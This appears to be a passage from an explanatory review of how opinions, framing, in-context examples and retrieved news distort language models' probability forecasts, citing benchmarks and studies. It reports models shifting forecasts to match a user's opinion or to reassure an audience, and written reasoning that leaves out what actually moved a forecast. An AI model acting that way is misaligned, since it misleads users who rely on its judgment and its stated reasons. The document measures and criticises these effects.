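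These were factual questions, so the sizes of the effects don't apply to forecasts, but the comparison between models is still useful. In a further test, half of the claims were true and corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions that warned against sycophancy had the similar drawback of making models less willing to accept good corrections.

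### Measuring the pull of an opinion

*BASIL* deals with this problem by comparing three versions of a question. In one of its tasks, a kind of forecast, the model reads part of a negotiation and gives the probability of a particular ending. All three versions include the same evidence. The first contains no opinion, in the second an unnamed person expects the outcome, and in the third the user expects it. An unnamed person's opinion is about as informative as an anonymous user's, so any extra shift in the model's probability from the second version to the third is a good measure of sycophancy.

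The framework also checks the answers against Bayes' rule. It calculates what the revised forecast should be from the model's original probability and its estimates of how likely the evidence is if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. Suppose a model starts from 15% for Apollo and estimates the probability of a competitor's withdrawal at 40% if Apollo happens and 20% if it doesn't. The revised forecast should then be 26%. If the model's forecast is 35% when asked directly, and 45% when the user also expects a withdrawal, the user's opinion has made an excessive revision worse. But if its direct forecast is only 18%, and the user's opinion raises this to 25%, the forecast moves closer to 26% for a bad reason. BASIL found that sycophancy mostly increased the error in models that already revised too much, but could reduce it in those that revised too little.

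In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure the same effect on the log-odds scale. They had language models generate more than 11,000 prompts about 349 claims, with users who sounded anything from sceptical to convinced. They tried to keep evidence out by choosing claims on which users are unlikely to know more than the model, and by discarding prompts that introduced new facts. Other models then read each prompt and reply and estimated the probability that the user and the replying model each assigned to the claim.

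A score of 20 means the model's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, leading models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Suppose a model with a score of 28 puts the chance that Apollo will withdraw at 15% when the user sounds undecided. If the user instead sounds 90% sure that it will, the model's answer would rise to about 25%.

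Scores were much higher when the user assigned a task, such as writing a plan that took the claim for granted, instead of asking a question. On these tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and the highest score among the leading models was 70. A score of 70 would raise the forecast for Apollo from 15% to about 45%. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user.

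The scores depend on which model writes the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. A model that scores near 0 may therefore still be swayed by a particular user's wording. The method also infers a probability from ordinary prose, and a model may be more or less easily swayed when someone asks for a number.

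In one part of *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models estimate the numerical probability of an uncertain event, with and without a line about the user's opinion or financial interest. The score is the shift in the forecast as a percentage of the largest shift possible in that direction. If a model's forecast rises from 15% to 23.5% because the user expects a withdrawal, it has moved 8.5 of a possible 85 points and scores 10.

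Eight of the nine systems tested scored between 9 and 20, and the other scored 35. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored lowest, at 9. Phan and colleagues selected questions on which answers tended to move, so these figures are better for comparing models than for predicting the shift on a typical question. The scoring also treats unequal shifts as equal. A rise from 15% to 23.5% and a fall from 15% to 13.5% both score 10, but the rise shifts the log-odds by 0.55 and the fall by only −0.12.

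A user's opinion, given without reasons, provides little evidence, and the fact that the user has invested in a company provides almost none. So a model that raises its forecast of the company's success because the user owns shares makes much the same mistake as one that lowers it because the prompt mentions Apollo 13.

### An audience to reassure

In 2025, someone ran a small informal test in which GPT-4o estimated the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, would be solved before 2040. The tester told the model that its audience was either a researcher or a policymaker, and in half the versions added that the model was trying to reassure this person. The tester ran each version eight times in separate conversations.

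The forecast hardly depended on whether the audience was a researcher or a policymaker. In both cases, asking the model to reassure the audience raised the forecast by nearly 30% (presumably percentage points). When the tester repeated the question within one conversation, the reassuring forecasts drifted down and the others drifted up.

The higher number is unjustified as a forecast, because a wish to calm somebody is not evidence about alignment. But the prompt told GPT-4o to reassure, and the model may have followed that instruction, so this test differs from one in which a user merely sounds anxious. The test also used only one question and eight runs per version, which gives little indication of how large the effect usually is. Still, the result suggests that it is safer to ask for the probability before asking for the reassuring letter.

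### Two answers that should add up to 100

A question can also affect a forecast through the outcome it names. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student doesn't. These two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers combine them into a score:

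skew = P(good outcome) − (100 − P(bad outcome))

If a model gives 65% for passing and 45% for not passing, the second answer implies a 55% chance of passing. The model's skew is then 65 − 55, or +10, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. The average skew was positive for 14 of the 16 models, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

But this score doesn't measure optimism. It equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so swapping the good and the bad outcome leaves it unchanged. A model that gives 90% for passing and 10% for failing has a skew of 0, however weak the student is. In a smaller set of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave good outcomes an average probability of 49.8% and bad outcomes 56.4%, yet it counts as optimistic, with a skew of +6.1 after rounding.

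The results do show that most models give a somewhat higher probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. This is a framing effect, in which the wording changes the answer even though the facts are the same. For example, a model might give Apollo a 20% chance of withdrawing when asked about withdrawal, but a 90% chance of going ahead when asked about that, which implies only a 10% chance of withdrawal. An experiment on precedents therefore has to keep the question's wording fixed, or it may confuse this effect with that of the precedent.

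The mismatch disappeared in 15 control questions that stated the probability or gave the odds of a simple game. For example, when the prompt said that a university programme accepted 25% of applicants, the models answered 25% for acceptance and 75% for rejection. This is reassuring about stated base rates, but the questions were very easy because the base rate was the answer. Someone who knows that 3 of 20 similar companies withdrew still has to decide how similar Apollo is to them.

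Cho and Koshiyama also checked whether sycophancy caused the mismatch. They replaced "a person" in the scenario with "you" or with a close friend asking for advice. A sycophantic model should have given the friend a more favorable forecast. The change made a difference of less than 2 points in the two models tested, which is evidence against sycophancy as the cause. The models could still be sycophantic when someone expresses a hope or an opinion, which nobody in these scenarios did. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, roughly a third of its skew.

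### One good or bad sentence

In another part of the study, the researchers added one positive or negative sentence to each scenario. Positive sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and negative ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the positive and negative versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Cho and Koshiyama call this "narrative susceptibility" and warn users about it.

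But the sentences were facts about the case, and a sensible forecaster should respond to such facts. One was that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. In a scenario about a start-up, the positive sentence was that several customers had stayed for multiple contracts, and the negative one was that expenses were growing almost as fast as revenue. Raising a forecast from 50% to 64% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which seems reasonable for the student's correct practice answers.

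So these shifts can't show that a hopeful or gloomy tone moves a forecast. To test tone, the extra sentence would have to contain no evidence. It could say, for instance, that the exam takes place in a bright room with a view of the sea, or in a damp basement. Even that could be weak evidence, because people may do slightly worse in damp basements. A story about a different student in another century would be a better test, and would also be an unrelated precedent.

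The models did not always handle real evidence well, either. In a separate set of questions, the evidence became stronger step by step, so the estimates should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, the five models tested departed from this pattern in about 28% to 33% of cases. A model can respond strongly to a relevant sentence and still fail to distinguish weak evidence from strong.

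### Forecasts written as a film script

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared two styles of prompt on 334 real questions with known outcomes, taken from a Metaculus tournament from summer 2024. Twelve models forecast the events, reading the same summaries of up to 30 news articles per question under both prompts. The direct prompt told the model to act as an excellent forecaster, weigh the factors on each side and give a probability. The narrative prompt asked for a script set on the day the question was decided, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event.

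Lu took the idea from an earlier study by Pham and Cunningham, in which GPT-4 predicted the winners of major Academy Awards well when it wrote a story about a family watching the ceremony. In Lu's experiment, the script made the forecasts of 11 of the 12 models less accurate. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.1352 to 0.1985. If o3's direct forecasts had matched the true probabilities, shifting each one by 25 percentage points would have worsened its score by about the same amount.

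The loss was smaller on a second set of 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened. o3's score rose from 0.1375 to 0.1544, and two of the Qwen models did slightly or clearly better with the script. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent across models, but its size varies.

Both prompts gave the same news, and the instruction to write a script added no evidence about the event, so a perfect forecaster would have given the same probability both times. The cause of the difference is less clear, because the narrative prompt also left out the advice to weigh both sides, set the conversation after the date of the news, and insisted that the two experts were never wrong. Without that last instruction, the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the experts regretted a failed prediction. Any of these changes could have harmed the forecasts, even if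 the fictional framing had no effect.

The kind of error is also evidence against a simple effect of mood. With the script, two Claude models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Their forecasts had become too cautious, which is different from becoming gloomier, since a question may ask about a good event or a bad one. To test whether a story itself makes forecasts worse, an experimenter could keep Lu's direct prompt word for word and add a page of unrelated fiction before the news summaries.

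## Solved examples whose outcomes lean one way

A prompt can show a model how to answer a question by including other questions with their answers. Researchers call these solved cases in-context examples, and a model's ability to pick up a task from them in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt. If a prompt contains one film review marked "Negative", another marked "Positive" and a third with no mark, a model will usually continue with one of those two words, even without an instruction to judge reviews.

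A precedent with a stated outcome looks a lot like an in-context example. Suppose the question about Apollo's share listing comes at the end of this list:

- Did the *Titanic* sink on its first voyage? Yes.
- Did the Golden Gate Bridge collapse in its first year? No.
- Did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse in its first year? Yes.
- Did the crew of Apollo 13 turn back without landing on the Moon? Yes.
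- Will Apollo withdraw its filing before the end of March?

All four cases are unrelated to the company, so the forecast should stay at 15%. But three of the four answers are "Yes", including the latest one, and a model that continues the pattern will lean towards "Yes" again, regardless of how gloomy the stories are. An experimenter could test whether the answers or the gloom caused the shift by rewording the questions. For example, "Did the crew of Apollo 13 land on the Moon? No." states the same fact with the opposite answer. If rewording the three disasters in this way lowers the forecast, the model was probably copying the answers.

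### The most frequent answer and the latest one

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 tended to copy labels from the solved examples in its prompt. In one test, the model read four solved examples and then labelled film reviews, half of which were positive. It chose the most common label among the examples far too often (majority-label bias) and also favoured the label nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). After three positive examples and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the three before it.

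When the smallest GPT-3 model in the study sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, adding a single solved example to the prompt cut its accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's category. A forecasting prompt with one precedent also contains a single solved example, but sorting entries isn't forecasting, and GPT-3 is now very old.

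Later studies disagree about how much the mix of labels matters. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama-2 and Mistral models and found that an uneven mix made little difference on most tasks unless it was extreme. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found a strong effect when GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether photographs showed malignant skin lesions. The models answered "malignant" more often as the share of malignant examples rose, and the relationship was nearly linear.

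Xu and colleagues also varied the share of malignant examples separately for patients with light and dark skin. The models' predictions for the two groups then moved apart by up to about 30 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the groups were men and women, the largest gap was only about 10 points, perhaps because the models were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray. An example seems to have more influence when it visibly shares a feature with the new case. If that also holds for text, the outcome of Apollo 13 might influence a forecast about a company called Apollo more than the outcome of the *Titanic* would.

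### Correcting for the examples

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no further data. They keep the examples in the prompt but replace the review to be classified with text that has no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Since "N/A" isn't a review, they count any departure from 50% as bias. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A".

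Suppose a real review gets 70% for positive and 30% for negative. Dividing 0.70 by 0.618 gives 1.13, and dividing 0.30 by 0.382 gives 0.79. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 59% and 41%. The correction subtracts 0.48 from every review's log-odds of being positive. With four examples, the correction raised the smallest model's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the largest model's from 93.6% to 94.3%.

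A constant correction works when the examples shift every answer by about the same amount. For one prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would have been right 94% of the time if they had counted a review as positive only when the model gave that label a probability above 68%, instead of above 50%. The model separated good reviews from bad ones, but its probabilities for "positive" were all too high. Bojic's gloomy theory of history had a similar effect on the forecasts for the invented nations, whose ranking hardly changed.

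The method needs two changes before it can work on forecasts. Its target of 50% has to change, because that figure is wrong for share listings if only 15% of companies withdraw. The way it adjusts the probabilities of answer tokens also has to change, because a forecast like "15%" can take several tokens and often follows paragraphs of reasoning. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier corrections for using only the first token of a longer label, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation".

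An experimenter could avoid both problems by asking for forecasts about an unnamed company, with and without the four examples. If the forecast is 25% with the examples and 15% without them, the examples have added 0.64 to the log-odds. Subtracting 0.64 from the log-odds lowers a 40% forecast for a real company to about 26%. But the subtraction would also remove the effect of any good evidence in the examples, so it makes sense only when they are known to be unrelated. Deleting unrelated examples is easier, unless they are needed to show the answer format.

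### When the share of outcomes is evidence

Copying the share of "Yes" answers can be right. Suppose the four past questions had instead been about software companies drawn at random from recent filings, and three had withdrawn. Adding them to the 20 companies in the reference class gives 6 withdrawals in 24, so the forecast should rise from 15% to 25%. If someone picked the three companies because they had withdrawn, the count is almost no evidence of how common withdrawals are, and a prompt rarely explains how its author chose the examples.

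Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied a case in which the share of heads in the examples is clearly informative. They showed small open models a series of coin flips and measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. Without any flips, all the models favoured heads. Describing the coin in words, such as saying it lands on heads 20% of the time, did little to change this in models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better.

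Examples of actual flips worked better than the description. Three examples brought the models noticeably closer to the correct probability, but even 100 didn't bring them all the way. In another test, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through a series of 100 flips. The models' probabilities roughly followed Bayes' rule, but with more weight on recent flips. Giving recent flips more weight makes sense when a coin may change, but the order in which a prompt mentions the *Titanic* and Apollo 13 isn't evidence about the event being forecast.

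If forecasts behaved like coin flips, a few solved examples could override a base rate stated in the prompt. A model might read that 3 of 20 similar companies withdrew and still lean towards "Yes" because the three examples above the question were answered "Yes". The newer models Jhang tested used stated base rates almost perfectly in structured problems, so this may mostly be a weakness of small models. Neither experiment combined a stated base rate with misleading examples in a forecast about a real event.

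Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the share of positive examples to the real base rate. Four examples can't match a base rate of 15%, because the closest possible shares are 0% and 25%. An exact match would take 20 examples, three of them withdrawals. Two "Yes" and two "No" examples may suggest a base rate of 50%, even though the mix looks neutral. An even mix would also misrepresent the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used, where the base-rate score of 0.216 implies that the rarer outcome happened about 32% of the time.

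### A judge with mostly "yes" examples

Researchers often use one language model to mark another's answers, and they put a few marked answers in the first model's prompt as examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) asked whether the mix of marks in these examples affects the model's verdicts. One model answered questions about short videos. A second model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compared each answer with the correct one and replied "Yes" to accept it or "No" to reject it.

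The judge saw four examples, with one, two or three marked "Yes". For the main comparison, the researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, whichever examples the judge saw. Two people also marked every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

| Examples marked yes / no | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
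|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 / 2, first version | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 / 2, second version | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 / 1 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human markers | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the human markers' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Three "No" examples did not lower the rate by a comparable amount. The number of mistakes hardly changed with the "Yes" examples. The judge made 73 on NExT-QA, compared with 63 to 82 with the other examples. But nearly all of the 73 were answers that the judge accepted and the markers rejected, so the mistakes no longer cancelled out in the average.

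Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "Yes", so extra "Yes" examples would add to the lean, while "No" examples would first have to overcome it. Their figures only partly support this. With two examples of each kind, the judge accepted about as many answers as the human markers did. With no examples, it accepted 55% of the answers in the full NExT-QA test set, which shows no lean, but 78% in MSVD-QA, which does. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" across the models it tested on yes-no questions, so models don't lean towards "Yes" in general.

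Another possible explanation is that the judge gave whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability, so a small shift could flip many borderline verdicts. Suppose 30 answers in 100 have a 45% probability of "Yes", and the examples raise this to 55%. The acceptance rate then rises by 30 percentage points, although no probability has moved by more than 10. If few answers lie just above 50%, an equal shift towards "No" will change very few verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the probabilities, so they can't check either explanation. A forecast given as a percentage would show only the 10-point shift, which is one reason not to expect a 30-point jump in a forecast about Apollo.

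The claim that the effect goes only one way also rests on little evidence. Only one set of examples had three "Yes" marks, and it contained a different mix of question types from the others. The researchers argue that this mix can't explain such a large jump, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. They also point to runs with a single example, in which the judge accepted 5 to 7 points more answers after a "Yes" than after a "No". On MSVD-QA, though, those runs look like an effect in the other direction. The judge accepted 77.7% of answers with no example, 78.4% after a "Yes" and 71.0% after a "No". (The model that answered the questions saw the examples too, so the answers themselves may have changed.)

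In these runs, acceptance rates on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which of five single examples was used. Researchers who test only the story of Apollo 13 could therefore mistake a peculiarity of that story for a general effect of unrelated precedents. They should use several stories and report how much the results vary between them.

### The same examples in a different order

In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) used made-up data to test whether the order of examples affects a model's predictions. Each example gave GPT-4o-mini ten input values and a result, which was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The model then predicted the result for new inputs. The order held no information, so reversing it should not have changed the predictions. The table shows the average error, with the change from the original order in brackets.

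| Number of examples | Original order | Reversed | Reversed, with a note that order means nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 1.480 (69%) | 1.261 (44%) |
| 20 | 0.772 | 1.019 (32%) | 0.890 (15%) |
| 500 | 0.783 | 0.798 (2%) | 0.828 (6%) |

Always guessing the average result would have given an error of 1.587. So with ten examples, reversing the order removed most of the model's improvement from them. When the researchers ran the original prompts twice, the predictions differed much less between runs than they did after the reversal.

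The note described the examples as "not in any particular order". It reduced the damage with 10 and 20 examples but didn't remove it, and with 500 examples the error grew. Liu and colleagues don't report a run that combines the note with the original order, so it's unclear whether the note made the model less sensitive to order or changed its predictions in some other way.

They suggest that position matters because of attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In a Llama model, the first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle. This explanation is plausible but not established, since Gupta and colleagues found that the amount of attention made almost no difference to how their models learned from coin flips.

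Unlike a forecast about a share listing, predicting a weighted sum is a quantitative task with a fixed formula. GPT-4o-mini also had to predict the sum without writing code, which would have solved the problem easily. Still, a researcher testing precedents can easily randomize the order of four past questions for each run, choosing from 24 possible orders. This averages out the effect of position, but not the effect of having three "Yes" answers.

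### One relevant example

Solved examples can also make forecasts much better. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this on 71 kinds of task in which a model continues a series of numbers, such as electricity use, with the help of a written description, which might mention a coming heat wave. One version of the prompt included a past case of the same kind, with its earlier numbers, description and outcome. The numbers and wording differed from the new case, but the description affected the outcome in the same way.

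This one example improved the forecasts of 14 of the 16 models. The average error fell by 14% to 56% for small models and by 48% for GPT-4o. The strongest models gained much less. Their error fell by 4% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already very accurate. One mid-sized Qwen model got 9% worse.

In the same study, models often explained correctly how the description should affect the numbers but then failed to apply this in the forecast. This suggests that the solved example helped by showing how large the effect was last time. Its outcome is also less useful to copy than a "Yes" answer, because it is a series of numbers on a different scale, and repeating it would usually give a poor forecast.

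Ashok and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant example, so part of the gain could come from seeing what a finished answer looks like. A third version of the prompt, with a solved case about rainfall before a question about electricity, would help to test this. If the rainfall example helped almost as much as a relevant one, little of the improvement would be due to the precedent's relevance.

These are forecasts of quantities, not probabilities of events. The experiments with film reviews, skin lesions, coin flips, video answers and made-up numbers don't concern real future events. Two recent systems reuse past questions to forecast real events, but they first turn those questions into general lessons. In *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model compares its original reasoning on a settled question with a second analysis written after the outcome is known, then revises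 its notes for that type of question. For app rankings, a useful note would be to check how an app's rank has moved recently and not to rely too much on its general popularity.

These notes improved the average Brier score for both models on both sets of questions. Methods that only stored past experience helped less consistently. *ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a similar system, which scored 0.147 when it kept updating its collection of lessons and 0.177 when it didn't. The system adds a lesson only if the lesson improves forecasts on a small set of settled questions. An unrelated precedent would pass that check only by luck, though a lesson that passes can still mislead once conditions change.

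Neither study varied the share of "Yes" outcomes, so neither can show whether that share affects a forecast. They do suggest using a past case to tell the model what to look for, instead of only how the case ended. For Apollo, the prompt could say that companies are more likely to withdraw when a close competitor has just done so. The model can then check whether a close competitor has just withdrawn, and the prompt contains no "Yes" for it to repeat.

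## News articles added to a forecasting question

The best forecasting systems search the news. In retrieval-augmented forecasting, a search system finds documents about the question and adds them to the prompt, because the model learned nothing about events after its training ended. The search can also add a historical precedent that nobody chose to include.

### From search query to probability

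Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested systems with a common design. For the question about Apollo, such a system would take these steps:

1. A language model writes five search queries, such as "payroll software share listing".
2. A search program looks through a news archive (17.4 million articles in Lu and Zhang's experiment) for the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries and the question. It considers only articles from the 60 days before the forecast.
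3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The basic version of the system keeps up to ten articles with a rating of at least 4.
4. The model condenses each remaining article into at most eight bullet points.
5. The model reads the bullet points, lists reasons for No and for Yes, and gives a probability. It does this five times, and the system reports the median.

The search might return an article about Apollo 13 because of the name, but the relevance rating would probably remove it. The story is more likely to get through as part of an article about the company. For example, a business reporter might open a piece on the filing with a paragraph about the failed Moon landing. The article would deserve a high rating, so the system would keep it. The prompt for the summaries calls for points that help a forecaster, even indirectly, so the summary might include the comparison with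 Apollo 13. In the last step, the comparison would appear in the same list as the facts about the company's finances.

Other systems search more flexibly. In Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster, each of the ten copies of the model chooses its own queries and uses the results of one search to plan the next. This helps a copy follow up a good lead, but a misleading article could also lead it to search for similar ones.

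### 150 questions with and without news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested how news affects forecasts on different subjects. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025. They removed questions that were too personal or trivial, such as whether a particular user would stay active on the site. They then drew 150 of the remaining 392 questions, 25 on each of six subjects.

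GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered every question twice, first with only the question and its date in the prompt, then with up to ten news snippets from before that date added. The table shows the share of correct Yes-or-No answers, averaged over the four models.

| Subject | Without news | With news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
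| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Accuracy across all six subjects hardly changed, going from 64% to 62%. The larger differences between subjects are uncertain because each subject has only 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's accuracy by 4 points. All four models also read about the same events, so a few unhelpful articles could lower all their scores. The subjects might rank differently with more questions.

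Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40. A correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so with 88% correct the average can't be worse than 0.34. The error may have arisen because the prompt asked for a "confidence", which could mean either the probability of Yes or the confidence in the answer given. This ambiguity doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

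### Share prices, tariffs and a trucking show

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news made models' forecasts worse. One is recency bias, in which a model gives recent news too much weight compared with longer-term patterns. For Apollo, this could mean reacting to two withdrawals in this week's news and neglecting the 17 of 20 similar companies that went ahead. Their own example is a question from June 11, 2025, about whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. The correct answer was No. The model gave a probability of 34% without news, and 54% with news that the index had recently returned to 6,000 and that analysts had raised their targets.

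The model may not have made a mistake here. Without the news, it had no current figure for the index, and it wrote that the chance would be 50% to 65% if the index had already reached 6,000. The news put the index at about 6,000, so 54% fits its earlier reasoning. The analysts' targets are more likely to have been an unjustified influence. The model mentioned that Barclays had raised its target to 6,050, the same number as in the question, but this target was for the end of the year and is weak evidence about the next two days.

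Models can also give too much weight to rumours. A report that Apollo's bankers are "considering" a delay is weaker evidence than an announcement, but a model might respond equally to both. Karkar and Chopra's example is a question from April 11, 2025, about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They write that the model switched from a correct No to a wrong Yes after reading headlines from late April and May about a likely increase. But in the full answer in their appendix, the model still says No, and its probability of Yes rises from 12% to 42%. Headlines from late April would also postdate the question, so the model should not have seen them. The answer in the appendix mentions reports that tariffs had already reached 125% or 145%. An increase from there to above 150% is fairly small, so at least part of the rise in the model's probability seems reasonable.

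The example closest to an unrelated precedent is a case of definition drift, where news articles change how the model interprets a term. The question was whether MATS applications would open in March, which they did. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and gave a probability of 58%. But most of the articles retrieved were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and takes place in late March. With these articles in the prompt, the model reasoned that a trade show opens registration months in advance, and lowered its forecast to 35%.

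A trucking show provides no evidence about an academic programme, so the log-odds shift should have been zero, but it was −0.94. The same thing could happen if a search for Apollo returned articles about another company with that name. The model confused the programme with the trade show, rather than treating the show's calendar as evidence about the programme's. The prompt didn't describe MATS, and one sentence of background would probably have prevented the error. That sentence wouldn't help a model that correctly identifies Apollo 13 as a spacecraft but still changes its forecast because of the story.

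### When the added number is a market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports results from Prophet Arena, a platform that tests models on live questions from the betting site Kalshi. GPT-4o searches the web for news about each question, and every model reads the same news summaries and the latest market prices. A price of 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 40%.

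The models' forecasts generally stayed close to these prices. On a sample of 100 events, the forecasts were most accurate on average when the prompt contained both news and prices, and least accurate when it contained neither. Forecasts made with prices alone were almost as accurate as those made with both, but their quality varied more.

A model has an anchoring index of 1 whether it copies a market price or a slot machine's number. But traders lose money when their prices are wrong, so prices tend to be higher for events that go on to happen. Suppose a model's baseline forecast for Apollo is 15%, the market price is 40%, and about 40% of events with that price happen. If the traders also have all the information the model has, the right forecast is 40%. The price raises the odds from 3:17 to 2:3, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, compared with 1 for the slot machine's number.

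How closely a model should follow a real market depends on the market. Alur and colleagues averaged the market price with their own system's forecast and looked for the weights that best matched the outcomes. For actively traded questions, the best average gave the market about two thirds of the weight. It had a better Brier score (0.106) than the market (0.111) or the system (0.126) alone. For 76 questions from ForecastBench, the market's best weight was only 0.14, though with so few questions, any weight from 0 to 0.58 would fit the data.

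Models can also give too little weight to an accurate price. On the same 76 questions, adding the price to the prompt improved the score of a model without search from 0.116 to 0.103. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have scored better by copying it.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* also found that the models were usually less confident than the market, especially when the market was nearly certain, and attributed this to the news articles. The comparison covers only outcomes that happened, so the lower probabilities could reflect either caution or a general tendency to give low probabilities. It also doesn't compare forecasts with and without the articles. Since models tend to hedge towards 50% anyway, the articles may have had little effect on their confidence.

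The same articles can move two models' forecasts in opposite directions. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, the market prices were 74 cents for a Madrid win, 15 for a draw and 14 for an Al Hilal win. The articles mentioned that Al Hilal's top scorer was injured, that Madrid's striker Kylian Mbappé had a fever, and that Madrid had a new coach. GPT-4o lowered the chance of a Madrid win to 70%, citing the uncertain line-up, while Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 79%.

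Gemini explained that expert analysis, betting odds and market data all favoured Madrid. These sources largely repeat the same information, because experts read the odds and the odds on different sites follow each other closely. Raising the forecast above the market price because the sources agree probably counts that information more than once.

GPT-4o also mentioned that Madrid had beaten Al Hilal before, a precedent the search had found although nobody had asked for one. One earlier match is weak evidence, and the explanation doesn't show whether it affected the forecast. Written reasoning can also omit material that did affect the forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential articles from prompts one at a time. In 23% of cases, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not.

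Some numbers in the news are predictions from automated websites. For a question about the price of Bitcoin on July 4, 2025, the search returned several of these websites, whose figures ranged from $82,822 to $121,797. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares this with a similar question five days later, for which the sources agreed more closely. Adding the sources improved the forecasts on one date and worsened them on the other, but the paper's text and figure caption contradict each other about which. The example therefore shows that adding sources can improve or worsen a forecast, but not that the unreliable websites made the forecasts worse.

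### What search adds, and what it gives away

Alur and colleagues provide good evidence that search can improve forecasts. On 498 ForecastBench questions, their system scored 0.1230 without search (lower is better). It scored 0.1140 when the model planned its own searches with the better of two search services, and 0.1217, barely better than without search, when it used three fixed queries to the other service. A system that searches badly may therefore gain nothing from the news, which could explain why some earlier studies found no benefit.

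A test like this has a serious weakness because the events are already over. The researchers tell the search service to return only material from before a certain date, but web pages change after publication. When Alur and colleagues requested information about the fashion company Tapestry as of July 21, 2024, the service returned the company's share price from July 23, 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. When they asked about a chess player's future rating, the service returned an updated page that covered his results for the following months.

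They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cut-off date. This seems to have made little difference to their own system, whose Brier score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 when they removed every answer that an automated checker had flagged. But later information made a large difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which at first looked like the best model on their set of actively traded questions, with a score of 0.1076. About 17% of its searches had returned such information, affecting 57% of the questions.

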